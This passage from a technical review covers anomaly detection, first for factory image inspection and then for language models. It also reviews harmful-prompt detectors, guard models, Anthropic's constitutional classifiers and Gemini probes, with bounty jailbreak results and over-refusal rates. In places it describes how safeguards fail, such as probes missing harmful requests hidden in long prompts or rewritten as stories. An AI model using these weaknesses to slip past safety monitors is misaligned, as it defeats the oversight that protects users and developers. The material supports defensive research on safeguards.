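Baitieva and colleagues could find the threshold that misses 2% of defects because they had defective images to test. An operator with only normal images can estimate the false-alarm rate, but not the miss rate.

In Lee's test of Clef-flash, the threshold strongly affected how many defects the model caught. Lee gave the model the product's name and asked whether the item had a visible defect. On MVTec AD, the model's probabilities ranked the images well, with an AUROC of 92.4%, but were much too low for defective products. At the default threshold of 50%, it caught only 43.6% of the defects. After Lee set the threshold using thirty normal images, it caught 71.2% and wrongly flagged 3.6% of the good products.

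The model and its ranking had not changed. In a batch of 10,000 parts, 100 of them defective, the new setting would find 71 defective parts, miss 29 and reject about 356 good ones. With this setting, the detector now needs images of the product, although the model's probabilities still do not depend on them.

Thirty normal images are enough to set the threshold roughly, but not precisely. A simple rule is to set it at the highest score among n normal images. The false-alarm rate, the chance that a new normal image exceeds the threshold, then averages 1/(n + 1). For thirty images this is 3.2%, close to the rate Lee measured. But the rate depends on which thirty images the operator picks, and one choice in twenty would lead to a rate above 9.5%. An operator who needs a rate of 0.1% would have to collect about a thousand normal images.

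If a detector ranks items at random, no choice of threshold will make it useful. On MVTec AD 2, Clef-flash's average AUROC was 66.8%, and for five of the eight products Lee could not show that it did better than chance. It may still have done so, because there were only 486 images for all eight products and the uncertainty for each one was large. Lee describes the product-level analysis as exploratory. Still, a manufacturer could not rely on the MVTec AD result when choosing this model for a new product. Even within MVTec AD, the AUROC for pills was 51.7%.

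On MVTec LOCO AD, adding one sentence that told the model what a normal product should contain raised the AUROC for logical defects from 46.6% to 70.5%. Even with this sentence, the model flagged good parts almost as often as defective ones at the default threshold.

Another approach is to set the detector's threshold using synthetic defects. *FLASH* (Das, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to suggest a plausible defect for a normal product and an image generator to draw it. It then cuts out the defect, checks it, pastes it onto many other normal images, and uses these images to set the threshold.

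The test used MVTec AD 2 and detectors already trained on normal images. The table gives image-level F1 followed by pixel-level F1, in percent. SuperADD is a recent detector that uses DINOv3 features.

| Detector | Threshold from real defects | Threshold from FLASH | Threshold from pasted textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 82.5 / 26.1 | 74.6 / 18.1 | 67.5 / 14.9 |
| AnomalyDINO | 81.5 / 33.6 | 77.1 / 26.1 | 62.2 / 17.5 |
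| SuperADD | 83.6 / 51.5 | 78.1 / 38.4 | 79.1 / 19.4 |

The first column is an upper reference because Das and colleagues fitted its thresholds on the same real defects they used for testing. Thresholds fitted on generated defects came fairly close at the image level, but at the pixel level they lowered the F1 of the five detectors in the full test by 22% to 49%. The gap also varied between products. For SuperADD, the threshold from generated defects worked almost as well as the one from real defects on fruit jelly (55.6% against 56.1%) but much worse on sheet metal (7.4% against 35.9%). On cans, even thresholds fitted on real defects gave a pixel-level F1 of almost zero.

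### Showing where the defect is

An inspector who receives an alarm needs to know where to look. PatchCore and WinCLIP produce an anomaly map as part of their method, but Clef-flash returns only a probability. Some tools try to explain such models by showing which parts of the image have the highest attention weights inside the network.

Using Clef-flash's attention to show where a defect is would mislead the inspector. Lee found that the attention of the part of the model that makes the decision had an average pixel-level AUROC of 39.1% on defective MVTec AD images, which is worse than chance. A map that always highlighted the centre of the image scored 76.0%. Detection did not change when Lee hid the image from this attention entirely.

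The decision still depended on the defect. When Lee replaced the defective blocks of each image with matching blocks from a normal product, 76.2% of the detected defects no longer triggered an alarm. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen normal blocks stopped the alarm in only 3.4% of cases. Information about the defect instead reached the decision through summaries that the main part of the model had already computed.

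Attention in that main part gave a better map, with an AUROC of 86.3%, but only when the request was about inspection. The AUROC fell to 27.1% when Lee asked only whether the image showed the product and removed the other references to inspection. PatchCore, using sixteen normal images, did better than any map from Clef-flash. It took about 0.01 seconds per product, compared with 0.6 seconds for Clef-flash on the same computer.

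## Detecting unusual inputs to language models

Some language models handle almost as narrow a range of inputs as a factory inspection camera. A bank's chatbot, for example, may use an intent classifier, which assigns each request a purpose from a fixed list, such as blocking a card or checking a balance. A news summarizer is meant for news articles. A cake recipe is clearly out-of-distribution for either system, and the methods from image research can be used with few changes.

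### Distance in embedding space

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes an embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers that depends on the token and its context. The simplest detector averages a text's embeddings into one vector and measures that vector's Mahalanobis distance to a single Gaussian fitted to the vectors of ordinary texts.

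Barkley and colleagues tested whether embeddings can be used to detect unusual inputs on CLINC150, a collection of short requests labelled by intent, without using the labels. The AUROC was 79.1% with embeddings from BERT, a model from 2018, and 90.3% with those from the much larger Qwen3-4B. On an easier test, which compared one collection of texts with others, BERT reached 96.5% and Qwen3-4B did slightly worse. The model computes the prompt's embeddings before it writes its first word, so a system can reject a request without generating an answer. Their more elaborate detector, ReSCOPED, added about 5.4 milliseconds, though its scores were unstable when based on only the first few tokens.

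Summarizers and translators have no classes, so the relative Mahalanobis distance needs a different background distribution for them. In 2022, Ren, Luo and colleagues adapted it to text generation by taking the distance to the training data and subtracting the distance to a broad collection of text from outside the task. If a summarizer was trained on news articles, a recipe is far from the training data but close to the general text, so it gets a high score. An oddly formatted news article may be far from both, so the two distances partly cancel and its score is lower.

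A likelihood ratio makes the same comparison with probabilities. A developer who fine-tunes a general model on bank requests can use the original (base) model as the background. The score is a text's log-probability under the base model minus its log-probability under the fine-tuned one. Suppose a question about an overdraft has a log-probability of −60 under the base model and −40 under the fine-tuned one, for a score of −20. A recipe request with log-probabilities of −55 and −58 scores 3, which marks it as much less familiar, even though the base model assigns it a higher probability than the overdraft question. The system has to run both models, and the score's quality depends on how well the base model covers the inputs the system receives.

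### Anomalies that averaging hides

Averaging token embeddings can erase the difference between two texts. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-token texts, with two numbers in each token's embedding. Ordinary texts contain one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and unfamiliar texts contain one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

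AP-OOD uses a weighted average instead. It learns a direction w and gives token s, with embedding zₛ, the weight

aₛ = exp(β w·zₛ) / Σₜ exp(β w·zₜ)

where β controls how strongly the weights favor some tokens over others. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the ordinary text's tokens have w·z = 2 and −2, their weights are 0.982 and 0.018, and the weighted average of w·z is 1.93. For the unfamiliar text, w·z is 0 for both tokens, and so is the average. The squared difference is 3.7, and the detector adds up such differences over many learned directions. At β = 0 all tokens count equally, and with as many directions as the embedding has numbers, the score is the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

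Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a summarizer trained on BBC articles. Such models fail even on text similar to their training data. Ren, Luo and colleagues had found that a BBC-trained summarizer given CNN articles often output only "All images are copyrighted". With 95% of ordinary texts again accepted, AP-OOD missed 12.9% of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, compared with 92.2% for the Mahalanobis distance. Both methods easily detected Reddit posts and casual dialogues. Averaged over all four sets, the miss rate was 4.7% with AP-OOD and 39.7% with the Mahalanobis distance.

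The gain was much smaller for an English-to-French translator, where AP-OOD's best version still missed 70.4% of the unfamiliar texts. On legal texts, its AUROC was 63% at best. A translator's training data are probably much more varied than one broadcaster's news, so a new subject may not be very new to the translator.

### What is unfamiliar to a general assistant?

Unusual inputs are especially hard to define for a general assistant, because its developers trained it on most public text and want it to answer nearly anything. Hofmann and colleagues list three obstacles: the training data are often secret, they are so broad that OOD examples are hard to find, and training happens in several phases, so it is unclear which distribution counts as normal.

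Each candidate definition of "normal" has a drawback. If it means the pretraining data, then insults, threats and accounts of crimes are in-distribution, because the public web is full of them. The examples used in later training are narrower, but developers want the assistant to go beyond them. Recent traffic shows what people ask, but that includes whatever misuse is already common. The operator can instead declare a scope, which makes the problem narrow again. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust The Typical* that nearly all detectors did very well when the system was meant for mathematics and the outliers were about philosophy, literature or cooking.

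For an assistant without such a scope, "unusual" can mean several things that need not occur together.

| Request | Unusual wording | Unusual topic | Harmful intent | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cake recipe, asked for with many typing errors | Yes | No | No | No |
| A clear question about the grammar of a nearly extinct language | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A polite request for help with a letter threatening a neighbour | No | No | Yes | No |
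| Tomorrow's opening hours of a village bakery, with no web access | No | No | No | Yes |

An operator worried about misuse wants to catch only the third request, but a detector of unusual wording or topics would flag the first two and miss it.

### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text of T tokens:

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. A string of random characters may have a perplexity in the thousands. A perplexity filter rejects prompts above a threshold, so it can block gibberish, including attack strings that look like gibberish, without being trained on examples of harmful prompts.

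Fluent harmful text passes a likelihood threshold because its words are predictable. A letter threatening a neighbour and an ordinary letter of complaint share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so a model may assign both about the same likelihood. A stricter threshold would not separate them and would mainly add false alarms for typing errors, rare languages and unusual code.

Perplexity can also be a weak sign of unfamiliarity in a narrow task. Hofmann and colleagues used the perplexity of the summarizer's own output to detect unfamiliar articles. The average AUROC was 63.8%, and on the CNN and Daily Mail articles it was 41.7%, worse than guessing. In translation, perplexity was competitive with the embedding distances. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this difference to an article having more good summaries than a sentence has good translations, so the summarizer may be unsure which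 words to choose even when the article is familiar.

### Hallucination as an OOD problem

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, apply OOD scores to the answer to find likely errors. A language model choosing its next token is a classifier with a very large number of classes, one for each token in its vocabulary. If ĉ is the top token and c an alternative, the distance from the feature vector z to the point where c would win is approximately

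D(z, c) = |(w_ĉ − w_c)·z + b_ĉ − b_c| / ‖w_ĉ − w_c‖

The numerator is the gap between the two logits. The detector divides this distance by how far z lies from the average training feature, averages the result over likely alternatives, and then averages over the whole answer. A low result suggests a hallucination. Usually only the developer can compute the average training feature, so Liu and colleagues instead use the point where the logits vary least. For the model in their case study, this point is the origin.

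On multiple-choice questions that require common sense, the score detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 69.2%, compared with 63.2% for perplexity. This modest gain concerns uncertainty more than novelty, because the questions answered wrongly came from the same dataset as the others. The score would miss wrong answers that the model gives confidently.

### Trust The Typical

Ganguly and colleagues detect harmful prompts with T3, a detector trained only on safe ones. They argue that adversarial prompts must depart from natural language to work, so a model of typical safe use will detect them. This is plausible for gibberish but much less so for a plainly worded harmful request.

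T3 embeds about 40,000 safe prompts with three text encoders. For each safe prompt xᵢ, let r(xᵢ) be the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the safe prompts. For each new prompt y, let r(y) be the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts. With m safe prompts, T3 computes four statistics:

- precision = 1 if ‖y − xᵢ‖ < r(xᵢ) for at least one safe prompt, and 0 otherwise
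- density = (number of safe prompts with ‖y − xᵢ‖ < r(xᵢ)) / (k·m)
- recall = (number of safe prompts with ‖y − xᵢ‖ < r(y)) / m
- coverage = 1 if ‖y − xᵢ‖ < r(y) for at least one safe prompt, and 0 otherwise

T3 uses three encoders to compute 12 numbers for each prompt. It then models the distribution of these numbers for safe prompts with either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the safe examples. T3 treats a prompt with unusual numbers as a threat.

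The second version had an FPR@95 of 2.0% on OffensEval and 3.5% on Davidson, two collections of offensive posts. Ganguly and colleagues compare these with 75.2% and 61.7% for "the best baseline". Those figures are for DuoGuard, a model trained to recognize harmful content, but Perspective API, a commercial service that scores toxicity, did better, with 51.7% and 10.7%. T3's advantage on Davidson is therefore about threefold, not nearly eighteenfold. T3 also had 17% to 19% on three of the other four toxicity sets, and Perspective API did better on one of them.

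### Safe prompts and harmful posts from different places

The safe prompts came from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, which contain instructions and questions for an assistant, while OffensEval and Davidson contain Twitter posts. A detector could therefore separate them by recognizing the slang, user names and sentence fragments common in tweets, without detecting offensive content. Lee and Kang found a related problem in vision, where detectors learned to recognize datasets. T3 never trains on the harmful dataset, but a difference in source can still raise its score.

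The safe collection may also contain unsafe text. The paper's appendix lists Anthropic's hh-rlhf as a fourth source, and Ganguly and colleagues say elsewhere that that dataset's supposedly safe examples contain extensive toxic content.

If T3 responds partly to the form of a text, it should do worse when the harmful prompts are also instructions or questions. The next table gives the AUROC for the support-vector version and for DuoGuard.

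| Harmful examples | Typical form | T3 | DuoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Posts | 99.4% | 82.7% |
| Davidson | Posts | 99.1% | 89.5% |
| AdvBench | Instructions | 95.8% | 82.4% |
| HarmBench | Instructions | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| MaliciousInstruct | Questions | 75.9% | 77.5% |
| BeaverTails | Questions | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| XSTest | Questions | 58.0% | 84.2% |

The results fit that prediction well, except on AdvBench. On BeaverTails and XSTest, T3 was not far above chance, while DuoGuard did about as well as it had on the posts.

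A test with 46 harmful requests reworded as innocent study questions indicates the opposite. T3 detected them with an AUROC of 98%, using only safe prompts from Dolly. Ganguly and colleagues suggest that these prompts express harmful intent in an atypical way. But all 46 came from one rewriting method, so they may share a style that Dolly's prompts lack.

T3's results across languages are open to the same doubt. Its AUROC for toxic prompts was about 98% in each of 14 languages, which Ganguly and colleagues take as evidence that harmful prompts have the same geometric pattern in all of them. But the safe prompts came from OpenAssistant in every comparison. The results don't separately measure how often T3 flags harmless German requests, which an operator in Germany would need to know.

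### Help from the other prompts in the test

AdvBench may be an exception because of how T3 uses a batch. Recall and coverage depend on r(y), the distance from a new prompt y to others in the batch. If a test contains hundreds of similar harmful instructions, each has close neighbours, so r(y) is small. Few or no safe prompts lie within that distance, so recall and coverage are close to zero. The same instruction in a batch of unrelated requests would have a much larger r(y), so it might look normal.

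Two results support this explanation. On AdvBench, an ordinary nearest-neighbour detector, which compares each prompt only with the safe ones, had an AUROC of 42.5%, and the Mahalanobis distance had 27.2%, so both tended to rate the harmful instructions as more typical than the safe test prompts. These detectors used one encoder, so the comparison with T3 is not exact. When Ganguly and colleagues removed recall and coverage from T3, its FPR@95 on four benchmarks rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%.

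The expected recall for safe prompts also depends on batch size. It is k/n, where n is the number of new prompts, so with k = 5 it is 0.05% in a batch of 10,000 and about 16% in a batch of 32. Ganguly and colleagues ran T3 on batches of 32 while a small language model was generating text, but they measured speed, not detection. T3 added 1.5% to the running time for 500 prompts and 6.0% for 5,000.

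Larger encoders also made T3 worse. The support-vector version's FPR@95 on OffensEval was 41.1% with a 4-billion-parameter encoder and 39.8% with an 8-billion-parameter one. The 2.0% result therefore depends heavily on the choice of encoders, even though one would expect a better encoder to represent offensive meaning at least as well.

### OR-Bench and WildGuardMix

Over-refusal means rejecting a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. OR-Bench contains many such requests, along with toxic prompts for comparison. T3 reached an AUROC of 93.4% on OR-Bench, about the same as DuoGuard's 93.1%. This result is better evidence than the one on tweets because both kinds of prompt come from the same benchmark.

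But Ganguly and colleagues refitted T3 on 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts before the test. The result shows that T3 can work for an operator with thousands of examples of the difficult but harmless requests it will receive. The test did not measure how many of these requests would be refused by the version trained on Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant.

Ganguly and colleagues claim that T3 reduces over-refusals by 75% compared with traditional methods, citing an FPR@95 of 22.2% for its Gaussian version and 25.2% for the other. They define FPR@95 as a false-alarm rate among safe prompts, but the figures do not fit that definition. The test had 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones. To two decimals, the first figure is 22.17%, which matches 133 out of 600 but no whole number out of 1,500 (332 would be 22.13% and 333 would be 22.20%). Of the 18 results in the comparison, 17 are whole-number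 shares of 600.

The reported figure is therefore almost certainly the miss rate, the share of toxic prompts accepted when the detector accepts 95% of the safe ones. If so, every detector was set to refuse 5% of safe prompts, and the comparison cannot show that T3 refuses fewer. Llama Guard, another trained model, had a figure of 14.8%, lower than T3's.

The 4.35% reported for the study questions is also a miss rate, since it equals two of the 46 harmful prompts but no whole number of the 250 safe ones. The results on tweets may be miss rates too, but those samples can contain up to 10,000 posts, so it is hard to tell from rounded percentages. The difference would matter in deployment. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful and 2.0% is the false-alarm rate, about one alarm in 210 would be real. If 2.0% is the miss rate, the false-alarm rate is 5% and about one alarm in 510 would be real.

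WildGuardMix contains ordinary and adversarial prompts labelled for harm. On the human-labelled part, T3's two versions had an FPR@95 of 38.1% and 36.6%, much worse than on the tweets but better than the other detectors tested. The safe half of this test again came from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. Ganguly and colleagues also counted every adversarial prompt as harmful, even those labelled harmless. T3's score could therefore improve when it flagged a harmless request for its odd wording, which an operator trying to avoid over-refusal would consider a mistake.

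A replication could remove most of these doubts using existing data. OffensEval, Davidson and WildGuardMix all contain harmless examples, which could replace the safe half of each test. The researchers would score each prompt individually and report how many harmless ones the detector flags.

Ganguly and colleagues made one comparison within a single source, between the preferred and rejected answers in hh-rlhf. Every detector had an AUROC of about 50%. This result is weak evidence against T3, because the two answers may differ by a single word and the preferred one may itself be toxic.

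## Classifiers trained to recognise harmful requests

Unlike T3, a harm classifier such as DuoGuard learns from both harmful and harmless text, so it can in principle flag a plainly worded threat and let through an oddly spelled cake recipe.

### From a written policy to a decision

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that Anthropic's developers begin with a policy, called a constitution, that lists in ordinary language what the classifier should allow and what it should stop. In the paper's chemical-weapons example, the constitution allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. The harmless categories help the classifier learn where the boundary lies.

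A language model that has not been trained to refuse then writes requests for every category, with harmful and harmless answers. The developers translate and reword these examples for variety. They also add model-written attempts to get around safeguards and a pool of harmless text from contractors.

Next, they fine-tune one language model to classify prompts and another to classify answers. After each token t of an answer, the second model estimates the probability pₜ that the complete answer is harmful. In the simplest version, training minimizes

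L = λ · L_text − Σₜ [y log pₜ + (1 − y) log(1 − pₜ)]

where y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and λ is its weight. Because there is an estimate at every token, the system can stop an answer partway through.

The last step is to set the thresholds. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most harmful attempts within fixed limits on false alarms. For example, the refusal rate on multi-turn conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points. When a score passes its threshold, a system can block the exchange or escalate it to a person or a classifier that uses more compute.

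### Moderation services, guard models and probes

A moderation endpoint, such as OpenAI's Moderation API, is an online service that checks text against a fixed list of harms. Guard models, such as Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard, do a similar job, but operators can often run them themselves. According to *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026), such models typically label a prompt, a response or a whole exchange as safe or unsafe, or name the kind of harm.

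Guard models do not have to be large. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) introduces a classifier with 86 million parameters that also highlights the words behind its decision. Its F1 on the WildGuardMix test set was 87.1%, compared with 88.9% for WildGuard, which is more than 80 times larger.

Other models take the policy as input each time they classify something, so an operator can change the rules without retraining. OpenAI released two of these, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, in October 2025. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested them with several policies at once, counting a classification as correct only if the model applied every policy correctly. The 120b model scored 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for the general-purpose GPT-5-thinking and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal model.

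According to the same report, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b had an F1 of 79.3%. A 304-million-parameter version of the lightweight guardrail nearly matched it, with 78.6%, when trained on ToxicChat's training data, but scored only 70.0% when trained on another collection.

Reading a policy also takes a lot of computation. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports OpenAI's statement that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches.

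The classifier that needs the least computation is a probe, which uses activations the main model already computes. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these activations and converts it into a probability. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate four-billion-parameter model needs about eight billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

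### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get around a model's safeguards on most questions in a dangerous field. Their first system guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and about 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for one. They submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. But this version refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a public service.

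The second system used a constitution about chemical weapons, many more harmless categories and a smaller fine-tuned model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In automated tests, the guarded model blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. The tests measured resistance to jailbreak methods absent from the training data, but every attempt concerned one of ten questions about chemical weapons, so they did not measure whether the classifiers could recognise new harms.

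On 5,000 real conversations, the second system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was larger for chemistry questions. Running the classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the earlier constitution, the false-positive rate on production traffic was about 1.74%, so how often the classifiers flag harmless requests depends partly on what the constitution covers.

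The 2026 system reads each answer together with its prompt, because a harmful answer can look innocent on its own. A linear probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the final score combines the two logits:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

One difficulty in training the probe is that the label applies to the whole exchange, although a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's logits over 16 tokens and weight the loss at each position by

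wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged logit and τ = 1. If three positions have averaged logits of −3, −2 and 4, the last gets 99.7% of the weight. Training then hardly penalizes the probe for treating the opening as harmless. In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break the safeguards, roughly 1.4% succeeded against the best probe.

The table compares four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five test questions.

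| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

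The new system's large saving is in computation. If the older system's overhead was close to the 23.7% reported in 2025, the new one adds less than 1%. The new system refuses 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues list for the older one. Their main comparison makes the improvement for users look larger because it uses the earlier figure of 0.38%, which measured the increase in refusals over an unguarded model.

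The evidence for greater robustness is also limited. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

Even so, refusing only 0.05% of traffic makes rare hazards much more manageable. If 100 of 1,000,000 requests were hazardous and the system caught 95 of them, about one in five of its 500 refusals would be for hazardous requests, compared with one in 527 in the opening example. However, nobody has measured what share of hazardous requests the new system catches in real traffic.

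### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained their main probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but not on long prompts, which took 22 times the computing resources to train on in one experiment. They then tested the probes on long prompts made up mostly of code, on existing jailbreaks, and on harmful requests that a language model had rewritten as stories.

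The first four columns of figures give the share of attacks missed. The last gives the share of short, ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Long prompts | Conversations | Existing jailbreaks | Rewritten requests | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 1.05% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.3% |
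| Selected probe | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.3% |

The first failure occurs because the probe averages scores across tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 4, while every harmless token scores −1, and the probe flags averages above zero. With 50 harmless tokens around the request, the average is 1.5. With 100,000, it is almost −1, and the probe misses the attack.

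An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem relevant, but a very long prompt can still dilute the signal. The selected probe instead computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest result, as PatchCore does with image patches.

Taking the maximum token score can also cause false alarms, because a long prompt has more harmless tokens that might score highly. One probe that used the highest token scores caught all the long attacks but flagged 82.1% of ordinary long prompts, compared with 1.2% for the selected probe.

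The selected probe's overall error was 2.64%, not far above Gemini 2.5 Flash's 2.04%. But this average weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so it can be low even though the probe missed 42.5% of rewritten requests. Conversations were also difficult, even though the training data included them.

A cascade can use the probe for clear cases and pass uncertain ones to the language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower measured error than either detector alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost of using the language model alone. The error bars were wide, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Kramár and colleagues say that this research informed the deployment of probes in user-facing versions of Gemini.

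### Why developers chose supervision

The laboratories' papers compare their safeguards mainly with other classifiers and prompted language models, so they offer little direct evidence that supervision beats anomaly detection. They do show why developers would prefer supervision. Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful cybersecurity requests closely resemble useful defensive ones and, to some extent, ordinary programming questions. A detector of unusual prompts has no basis for separating them, but a classifier can learn the difference from examples of both. It can also learn to accept unusual but harmless requests.

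Language models have made those examples easy to produce. Sharma and colleagues could generate new training data from a revised constitution instead of collecting it by hand. A fairly small set may be enough. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) trained a guard model on reasoning written by a larger model and found that the gains leveled off beyond about 5,000 examples. But generated labels can be wrong. The lightweight guardrail learned which words to highlight from GPT-4o-mini's labels, which agreed only moderately with a human annotator's.

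A written policy also lets people inspect and dispute the intended rules. An operator can explain that a request fell under a forbidden category, which is more useful than saying that its embedding was far from those of other requests. The classifier may not follow the policy, so an auditor still has to test its decisions.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all describe systems that use classifiers for specified harms. Google says it has deployed probes. OpenAI uses small classifiers to decide which content Safety Reasoner should assess, sometimes after the user has received an answer. Anthropic ran its probe-based system in a shadow deployment from December 2025 to January 2026, testing it on real traffic without letting it affect the answers. These documents do not list every system the companies use, and Sharma and colleagues withhold some details for security, so the companies may also use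 anomaly detectors they have not described.

### Harms missing from the training data

A classifier trained to block requests about chemical weapons won't necessarily block requests about a new kind of financial fraud. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* tested how well training carries over to unseen categories of harm by removing four randomly chosen categories from the training data and comparing the resulting classifier with one trained on all categories. The table gives F1 on harmful prompts from each category.

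| Category removed | Trained on all categories | Trained without the four |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3% | 62.2% |
| False or misleading information | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7% | 100.0% |

Three of the four results are encouraging, but those three categories resembled others that remained in the data. For instance, the classifier still saw examples of hate speech and of harm caused by misinformation. Copyright violations are less like other harms, and the request itself may sound friendly. The share of copyright violations caught fell from about 77% to 45%, if the scores come from harmful prompts alone, as the perfect result for violence suggests.

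The training and test prompts also came from the same collection, WildGuardMix, so familiar phrasing could have helped a classifier even when the topic was new. The experiment therefore probably underestimates how hard it is to recognise a new harm in prompts from a new source.

Coverage can be uneven even when no category has been deliberately removed. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guard models against Instagram's published rules and found an average F1 of 71.5% for hate speech but only 27.3% for identity misrepresentation. The paper attributes such gaps to some risks being underrepresented.

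### New sources, formats and languages

Holding out a whole dataset is a stricter test of whether a classifier relies on familiar phrasing. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compiled 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, trained linear probes on all but one, and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. With a Llama model, the AUROC was 99.6% in ordinary cross-validation and 91.2% when the test dataset was excluded from training. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

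Another classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the dataset is an easy shortcut to the label. Lee and Kang found the same problem in image detectors. Fomin works for a security company, but others can check the result using the released code.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found much larger drops when each probe was trained on only one harmful dataset. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new examples from the datasets they were trained on, but caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar datasets. Probes on larger language models were not reliably better.

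To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of requests with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became a question about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests, but recognized most of them as harmless after a language model reworded them.

More varied training can reduce this dependence on wording. Wang and colleagues' probes, each trained on a single dataset, wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts in XSTest, which contains questions such as how to "kill" a computer process. The larger lightweight guardrail flagged 22.0% after training on AEGIS2.0, but only 1.6% after training on WildGuardMix. The probes' poor results therefore show the risk of narrow training data, but they don't indicate how often a production classifier fails.

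The format of a request can also change. A request to leak private data might appear in a chat message or in the action log of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools. Pham and colleagues found that public guard models often failed outside the formats they had been trained on. For every public model tested, confidence differed from accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on average on at least one unfamiliar format. If only low-confidence cases are sent to a person for review, the classifier's confident errors will be missed.

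Evidence on unfamiliar languages is weaker. The lightweight guardrail's tests were mostly in English. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but with general exam questions in a chat setting, not by having it classify content under a policy. Neither set of tests measures how much detection worsens when a language is missing from the classifier's training data.

### Retraining and general-purpose judges

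Developers can often fix a gap once they find it. Pham and colleagues used a language model to rewrite 1,000 safety cases as conversations and agent logs, then trained a small guard model to give different versions of the same case similar internal representations. They also penalized overconfidence more than underconfidence, since a person can review an uncertain case.

The average F1 rose by 45.1 points on three benchmarks with new log formats or unfamiliar policies, while performance on ordinary prompts and responses hardly changed. This is strong evidence that retraining can help a classifier recognize familiar harms in other formats, but weaker evidence about completely unfamiliar formats, because the training data already included generated agent logs. The evaluation also doesn't test new categories of harm.

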